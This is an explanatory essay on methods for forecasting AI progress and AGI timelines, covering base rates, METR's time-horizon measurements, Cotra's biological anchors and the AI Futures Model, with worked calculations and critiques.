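Forecasters clearly underestimated progress on benchmarks from 2019 to 2022 and were roughly right for 2025. They may have learned from their mistakes, but the groups also differed. AI Digest's respondents were mostly enthusiasts, whereas the 2022 tournament had many superforecasters with no special interest in AI. Anyone who now adds a fixed correction to forecasts because AI has progressed faster than people expected could overshoot, as forecasters did on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies were training hard for that test and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments and can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%.

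AI has progressed unusually fast in mathematics, even compared with other benchmarks. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to find and prove top theorems within ten years, and a 50% chance within fifty. The progress is probably so fast because a computer can check proofs, which lets a model practise on its own and reliably learn whether each proof is correct. Programming has some of the same advantage. Forecasters might have done better if they had considered how easily a machine can check the work instead of how hard the work is for people.

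Forecasts of AI revenue have been both too high and too low, and compounding explains the size of the errors more than any consistent bias does. If revenue grows fivefold each year and a forecaster expects threefold, the forecast is 40% too low after one year and 64% too low after two. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than a benchmark because it reflects what customers think AI is worth to them, although a company can raise it by selling at a loss.

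Forecasts about society have been the least reliable. People expected more public alarm, a quicker response from China, and far more driverless cars than there turned out to be. In each case the pace depended on something other than AI's ability: voters' other worries, a government's choices, or how safe a car had to be before anyone would remove the driver. Epoch AI adds that forecasters had less good data on such things to extrapolate from. But forecasters don't always expect too much change. Most thought the weapons rating for OpenAI's models wouldn't rise, and it did. That rating depends mainly on what a model can do, and forecasters underestimated it as they had the benchmark results.

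The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. This fits most of the record except revenue.

### Whose long-range forecasts to believe

The people who did best on these questions disagreed about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

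People with very different timelines can agree about next year's test scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects it soon. They differ less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers. Even an accurate benchmark forecast can't settle that disagreement. Forecasts of revenue, or of whether an AI can arrange a wedding, come closer to settling it.

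The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

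## A first estimate from base rates and measured trends

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a rule that simply extended current trends did better than the typical forecaster. Someone starting a forecast of AGI can also get a first number without a theory of how AI works, by using a base rate or extending a measured trend. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Base rates give AGI a low chance in any one decade, while extending the best-known trend suggests very capable AI within a few years, so a forecaster needs to know what each method leaves out.

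### Laplace's rule

AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the 70 years since, nobody has built a system that people generally accept as AGI. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of success after such a run of failures when you know nothing else.

His rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely.

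1. For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Averaging this over all values of p gives ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).
4. Dividing the third line by the second gives the chance of m more failures for someone who has already seen n. It is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With 70 failures so far, the chance of ten more is 71/81, so the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. The median date is 2097, because the rule always puts the median about as many years ahead as there have been years of failure.

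Counting in months instead of years changes the ten-year figure only from 12.3% to 12.5%. The starting date matters much more. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, counts 14 years without success and gets a ten-year figure of 40%. The rule also gives absurd answers early on. In 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten.

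### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's series of trials but dropped the assumption that the first one has a 50% chance. The forecaster instead chooses a first-trial probability by looking at how often comparable projects succeed. If that probability is 1/X, the chance of success within the next m trials, after n failures, is

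m / (n + m + X − 1)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. A larger X has the same effect as adding failures to the record.

Davidson also questioned whether a trial should be a year. If progress comes from research, a year in which 100,000 people work on AI should count for more than one in which 100 do, so a trial can instead be a fixed amount of research or computing power. In the last column below, one trial is the amount of research done in an average year since 1956. The column's figures are based on the assumption that the next decade will bring as much research as the previous seven combined, and so will contain 70 trials instead of ten.

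| Chance on the first trial | Ten-year chance, counting years since 1956 | Counting years since 2012 | Counting research since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% | 29% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 6% |

With a low first-trial probability, the starting date hardly matters, but the definition of a trial changes the answer about sixfold.

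Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a chance of about 8% that AGI, meaning software able to do virtually any cognitive task, will exist by 2036. Other reasonable inputs gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, the central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

Davidson also tried giving weight to several versions of the model and updating those weights using the record of failures. Suppose someone in 1956 had trusted Laplace's version and the 1-in-300 version equally. Laplace's version gives a 1.4% chance of 70 failures in a row, and the other gives 81%. After 70 failures, the weight on Laplace's version should have fallen from 50% to less than 2%. The record therefore counts against the assumption behind the 12% figure.

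### The choice of comparison class

A first-trial probability has to come from a comparison class, a set of past cases that resemble this one, and AGI belongs to many such classes. One is the goals that early AI researchers set themselves, which included beating the world chess champion, translating between languages and proving theorems. Machines have reached most of the goals in that class other than AGI. Another is the ambitious technologies that people have pursued since the 1950s, such as fusion power stations and a cure for ageing, which nobody has achieved.

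A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that Davidson's numbers should apply equally to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or accurate forecasting ten years ahead. People who find 8% reasonable for AGI but too high for mind reading may well be right, but their judgment must then rest on what they know about AI specifically rather than on the base rate.

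Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of independent attempts with an unknown chance of success. Another reader went further in a comment on the LessWrong copy, objecting that nothing in the history of AI corresponds to a first trial, so its probability is meaningless and the method useless. The objection is sound as a description of research, which isn't a series of random yearly draws. But anyone who gives a probability for the next ten years is implicitly assuming some rate of success, and writing the rate down lets other people dispute it.

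Base rates fail when the conditions behind them change. From 2000 to 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a rate of one solution in roughly 150 problem-years. That rate implies about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six would be solved in 2026. AI systems settled two of them between September and November of that year. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the base rate, which reflected only work by people. To notice such a change in time, a forecaster has to measure what AI can do.

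### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used measurement comes from the evaluation organisation METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR does this in four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

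1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length, t.
2. The AI attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the AI's chance of success, p, on tasks of different lengths: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.
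4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, so log₂ t = α/β.

An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks much faster than a person, so the two hours aren't its working time. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

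Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about five minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that it had been growing faster since 2024. Later models confirmed this, with a doubling time of about four months since mid-2024.

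METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one human working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

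### Seven months or four

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after k months it has grown from h₀ to

h = h₀ × 2^(k/d)

Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would double about 3.4 times in two years at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months. It would then be about 130 hours, a little over three working weeks. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, it would double six times and reach about 770 hours, more than four working months. The two estimates differ by a factor of six after two years and 14 after three.

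GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, seven months after the 12-hour estimate. The slower rate implies 24 hours by then, and the faster rate implies about 40, roughly a working week. That favours the faster rate only slightly, because the starting point was so uncertain. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and that a METR researcher stressed how noisy the figure was.

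Ajeya Cotra's forecast for software tasks ran into the same difficulty and looked too low by March 2026. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that in January she had extrapolated to a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. A few weeks later, with the estimate already at 12 hours, her median allowed for only one more doubling in ten months.

### Limits of the time horizon

Critics often object that half the attempts fail at the 50% horizon. Toby Ord noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's 80% horizons were about a quarter as long as its 50% horizons. With that ratio, METR's curve implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. An AI with a 12-hour horizon would then complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, 38-minute tasks 95% of the time and seven-minute tasks 99% of the time. METR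 doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

METR found, as Ord reports, that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling at almost the same rate at 50% and 80% reliability, every 212 and 213 days. On those figures, AI can do with 80% reliability what it could do with 50% reliability 14 months earlier. At the newer, faster pace, the delay would be about eight months. Marcus therefore overstates the case in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when he argues that a chart requiring only 50% success gives no information about reliability, the main weakness of generative AI.

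The tasks are also much tidier than most work. A program can grade them, the instructions are complete, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR rated its longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that these tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has found similar exponential growth in other subjects, but from very different starting levels.

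The people who set the task lengths were skilled but new to the code. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, someone who already knows a project may be up to ten times faster, so a 12-hour task in METR's set might take that person little more than an hour. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times.

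These weaknesses affect the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to better people, a bias that could change the doubling time and that the available data can't rule out.

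Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to be cautious about the slope. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI made the easier jump between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the apparent speed-up around 2024 may come from the choice of scale. This effect does not explain the fast growth from one hour to a working week.

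By 2026 the tasks were also too easy to measure the best models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set nearly saturated. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours until it had new tasks.

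### Evidence from real work and open-ended tasks

Two AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

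An AI with a horizon of a working week should do far better than 46% on three-hour tasks. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam calculates that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark-based estimates predicted.

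The same company's figures show much faster growth at lower success rates. Between March and October, the odds of success rose about 2.8-fold on the shorter group of tasks and about 3.6-fold on the longer group. If odds fall in proportion to task length, as they roughly do in METR's data, the 50% horizon was doubling every four to five months, about as fast as METR's. This calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI, but it suggests that AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming dependable on short ones. Employers will care more about the progress on long tasks if they can check the output, and more about dependability if they can't.

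In its November update, METR also tested AI systems on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has also proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The measure does not depend on fixed tasks with a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between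 zero and $3,300. The cost figure for people came from two interviews and an AI's estimate, and METR considers it very uncertain. A series of such measurements could eventually replace the time horizon, but one contest is not enough to show a trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An alternative is to combine many existing tests. The research group Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI an ability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It assumes that the AI's expected result on the benchmark is

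1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s describes how sharply that benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the published results. Two AI systems that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both, so the index can continue after any one benchmark reaches its maximum. Its drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning. Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

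The blog post *METR Time Horizons* finds that the index has been rising about twice as fast since early 2024, and that METR's data show a similar change. The agreement is some confirmation of a speed-up, although the two measures share a bias. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and AI companies can train heavily. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

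METR based its estimate of a further speed-up at Anthropic on the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) puts the rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Naam thinks much of the public part of this acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that "speeding up" has a definite meaning when applied to AI. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI has equal steps. A rise from 50% to 55% on a benchmark removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half. Lewis's point rules out many claims about AI in general, but we can still forecast the measured quantity. For example, a prediction of a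 130-hour horizon for 2028 can be right or wrong regardless of what 130 hours would mean for intelligence.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust an extrapolated trend. They modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock of typical size K. A forecaster who estimates the average from the last m yearly changes, and extends it τ years ahead, makes two errors. The new shocks add K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated average is also slightly wrong, and τ years of compounding turn that into a further K²τ²/m. Together:

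Expected squared error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

At first the error grows with the square root of the distance τ. Once τ exceeds m, the error grows nearly in proportion to τ. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years, which multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from the data available in earlier years and comparing them with what followed. Once rescaled, the errors had nearly the same distribution regardless of the technology or how far ahead the forecasts looked. Their full model lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes long-range errors larger than the formula above implies. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this approach with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.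 The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The formula can be used to roughly estimate the uncertainty in METR's trend. The horizon grew by about 1.7 doublings a year from mid-2019 to mid-2024, and by about three a year for the next two years. These seven yearly changes average 2.1 doublings, with a K of about 0.63.

| Years ahead | Typical error in doublings | Horizon too high or low by a factor of | Same error expressed as time |
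|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5 months |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7 months |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13 months |
| 10 | 3.8 | 14 | 22 months |

The horizon grows so fast that a large error in it causes only a fairly small error in the date, but these figures are too optimistic. The change in 2024 lasted, so the yearly shocks carry over from one year to the next. Also, Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which may behave differently from test results. Above all, the formula assumes that growth continues. METR has seen no slowdown, but a curve that later levels off also looks exponential at first, and METR warns that small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

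### From a horizon to a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster must decide what length of task matters and how reliably AI must complete it. The table shows when AI would complete software tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The third row divides the horizon by ten to allow for people who know the code. The fourth instead divides it by 33, Naam's figure for the gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI.

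| Standard | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 3.8 | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 5.8 | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 80%, against someone who knows the code | 9.1 | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 80%, on real work at an AI company | 10.8 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |

The choice of standard changes the date by two and a half to four years, which is more than the typical error from extrapolating five years ahead. Naam would put the last row even later, because the gap between benchmarks and real work has been widening.

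Even the table's last row covers only software work, and AGI requires much more. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that this made METR's results poor evidence for AGI within five years, but better evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive work should be able to do a month of programming reliably, so going by the table, a demanding version of AGI is unlikely before 2028 unless progress speeds up again. Davidson's 8% and Laplace's 12% don't account for the growth in METR's time horizon from two seconds to a working week since 2019, so a first estimate for the next ten years should be higher than either. How much higher depends on how closely progress in other cognitive work follows progress in software.

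## Estimates from models of AI progress

Unlike a trend line, which only extends past growth, a model includes a claim about what causes the growth, and so about what would speed it up or slow it down. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, may have grown so fast because AI companies kept buying more computing power and finding better algorithms. If so, a shortage of chips would slow that growth, and AI that helped to find algorithms would speed it up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) applies this reasoning to updating a forecast. If AI turns out to be more useful to AI researchers than expected, a forecaster should conclude that AI is further along and also that the remaining progress will come faster, a speed-up that extending a trend line would miss.

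The drawback is that every cause in a model needs a number, and many of the numbers are guesses. The two most influential models have been Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020), which starts from the human brain, and the AI Futures Model (2025), which starts from what AI can already do.

### Biological anchors

In her report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined the term more exactly as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast.

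Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had estimated how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train an AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows what counts as "training" a brain, so she weighted six answers, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises:

| Anchor | What training would require | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
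| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
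| Evolution | All the computing in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Far more than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The evolution figure is ten trillion times the lifetime figure and assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

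The three anchors with a "horizon" carry 65% of the weight. For them, the number of operations is

F × D × H

F is the number of operations the network performs to process what a person takes in during one second. D is the number of training examples, which rises with the size of the network. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. The horizon is very short for a program that predicts the next word, but it might be weeks for one that learns to run research projects. Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty.

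She then estimated when somebody could afford the training:

- The price of computing halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Together these give about 1.3 doublings a year, so effective computing power, which is hardware adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 powers of ten. The gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 powers of ten. At that rate, closing it takes 29 years, which gives a date of 2049.

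Cotra's full calculation used all the anchors and gave about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. Epoch AI describes that date as a soft upper bound because researchers might find a cheaper method than training one enormous model.

### The inputs that proved wrong

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she came to think AI would only have to automate most AI research, rather than do almost everything a remote scientist does, because it would then speed up the rest. She also put more weight on short horizons because programming gives quick feedback, and she found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed.

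Cotra's largest error was in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she expected the efficiency of training to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and this task was easy. Cotra also assumed a slower rate than the study found, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. A 16-month halving time is an improvement of 68% a year, so roughly a third of the error (on a logarithmic scale) came from this adjustment and the rest from the study.

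She also left out the lengthening of training runs. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close. Astral Codex Ten puts the overall growth in effective computing power at 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates a successor to Cotra's model, gives about 12-fold against 2.5-fold. Here is how long the 11.5 powers of ten take at different rates:

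| Growth in effective computing power | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 21 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 11 | 2031 |

At the fastest of these rates, a thousandfold error in the number of operations would move the date by less than three years. The growth rate mattered far more than the nematodes that critics made fun of.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model let AI speed up AI research, which brought the median forward by about ten years. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer measurements into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave 2030. Many forecasters now expect a date around then, but their agreement doesn't test the method, because nobody has yet built transformative AI. Forecasts also depend on how strictly the term is defined. One commentator who takes "ten times the growth" literally still has a median of about 2045, and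 doesn't think events have refuted the original report.

### Yudkowsky's and nostalgebraist's criticisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. His dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary Moravec predicting strong AI in 2010. Yudkowsky argued that an AI will use computing power so differently from a brain that the brain's usage is almost no guide to how much the AI will need. He also argued that people can sometimes foresee that a technology will come, but almost never get the timing right until about two years beforehand.

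He also thought that 2050 was too late, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones before then. These two positions are compatible, since a person who doesn't know the right date can still know that an estimate leaves out some ways AI could arrive earlier.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of Cotra's error but, so far, wrong about the reason for it. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm has overturned her calculation. Progress came from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as she had assumed, but it came faster than she expected.

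The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the report, for all its detail, rested on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long fall in the price of computing) would continue. If computing power grows for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. That is true, but the date still depends on how large the gap is between the computing power needed and what people can afford, and on how fast that gap closes. The report's biggest weakness turned out to be its forecast for algorithms, which nostalgebraist criticized only briefly, noting that it relied on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had admitted spending less time on it than on any other main input.

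Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified a related fault in Cotra's model. She spread the required operations over many powers of ten but used single values for important growth rates. The model therefore understated the uncertainty, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

Some people suspected that forecasters choose inputs to match a date they already believe. One forecaster reset Cotra's inputs and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why anyone needed the model if it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050. The forecaster replied that working through the inputs had changed their intuition about the date, not the other way round. Outsiders can't verify that, but because Cotra published her inputs, they could find the faulty one and replace it, which they couldn't have done if she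 had offered only a hunch.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model also uses effective computing power, but it estimates how much AI needs from measured performance. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, at which point a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
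2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research.
3. AI improves itself. It comes to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then reaches superintelligence, which the group defines as exceeding the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

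In each stage, progress depends on human researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments, and improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Running the model many times with different inputs produces a probability distribution.

The last stage might take months or many years. If AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the one before. With Eli Lifland's inputs from December 2025, improvements in taste alone produced this pattern in 38% of the runs. In the middle case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so progress also needed more computing power.

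The group admits that only some of its model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Thomas Kwa builds an alternative with eight inputs, puts the number in the group's model at 33.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length that an Automated Coder would need, which nobody knows. Daniel Kokotajlo first required an 80% horizon of three years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found Lifland's figure, 125 years, in the supplementary material. One year and 125 years are seven doublings apart, or more than two years of progress at four months a doubling.

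In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one of which uses revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the group extends that relationship and guesses what a leading developer would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company keeps for its own research.

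The other method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The group gives this method the most weight because its target is clearer. An AI that can replace all the programmers must speed up coding a lot, whereas the time horizon it needs could be a month or a century.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift calculation before he settled his uplift inputs.

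### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extend is the uplift minus 1. If it doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is the uplift now and U₁ is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings, so the milestone arrives after 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

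| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |

In the full model's middle case, the uplift at the milestone is 32. Using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months, because the difference is only 0.7 of a doubling. The doubling time and today's uplift matter much more. With an uplift today of 1.2, a doubling time of eight months and a milestone of 32, the forecast date is the middle of 2031.

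The calculation assumes steady exponential growth and no deliberate slowdown. In the full model, the doublings speed up somewhat near the end, as AI becomes able to do the remaining coding tasks.

### How much AI speeds up programmers today

METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' estimates had a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 across all of AI researchers' work, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo settled on 2. Kwa had assumed between 1.33 and 2 for January 2026.

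Surveys probably overstate how much AI speeds people up, since an earlier METR study found that people consistently overestimate this. Respondents may also interpret the question differently. In the AI Futures Model, making every programmer ten times faster has about the same effect as having a hundred times as many programmers. An employee who feels that AI has added three colleagues, making four workers in all, should therefore report an uplift of about 2.

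The evidence for the doubling time is even thinner. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in use by April, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

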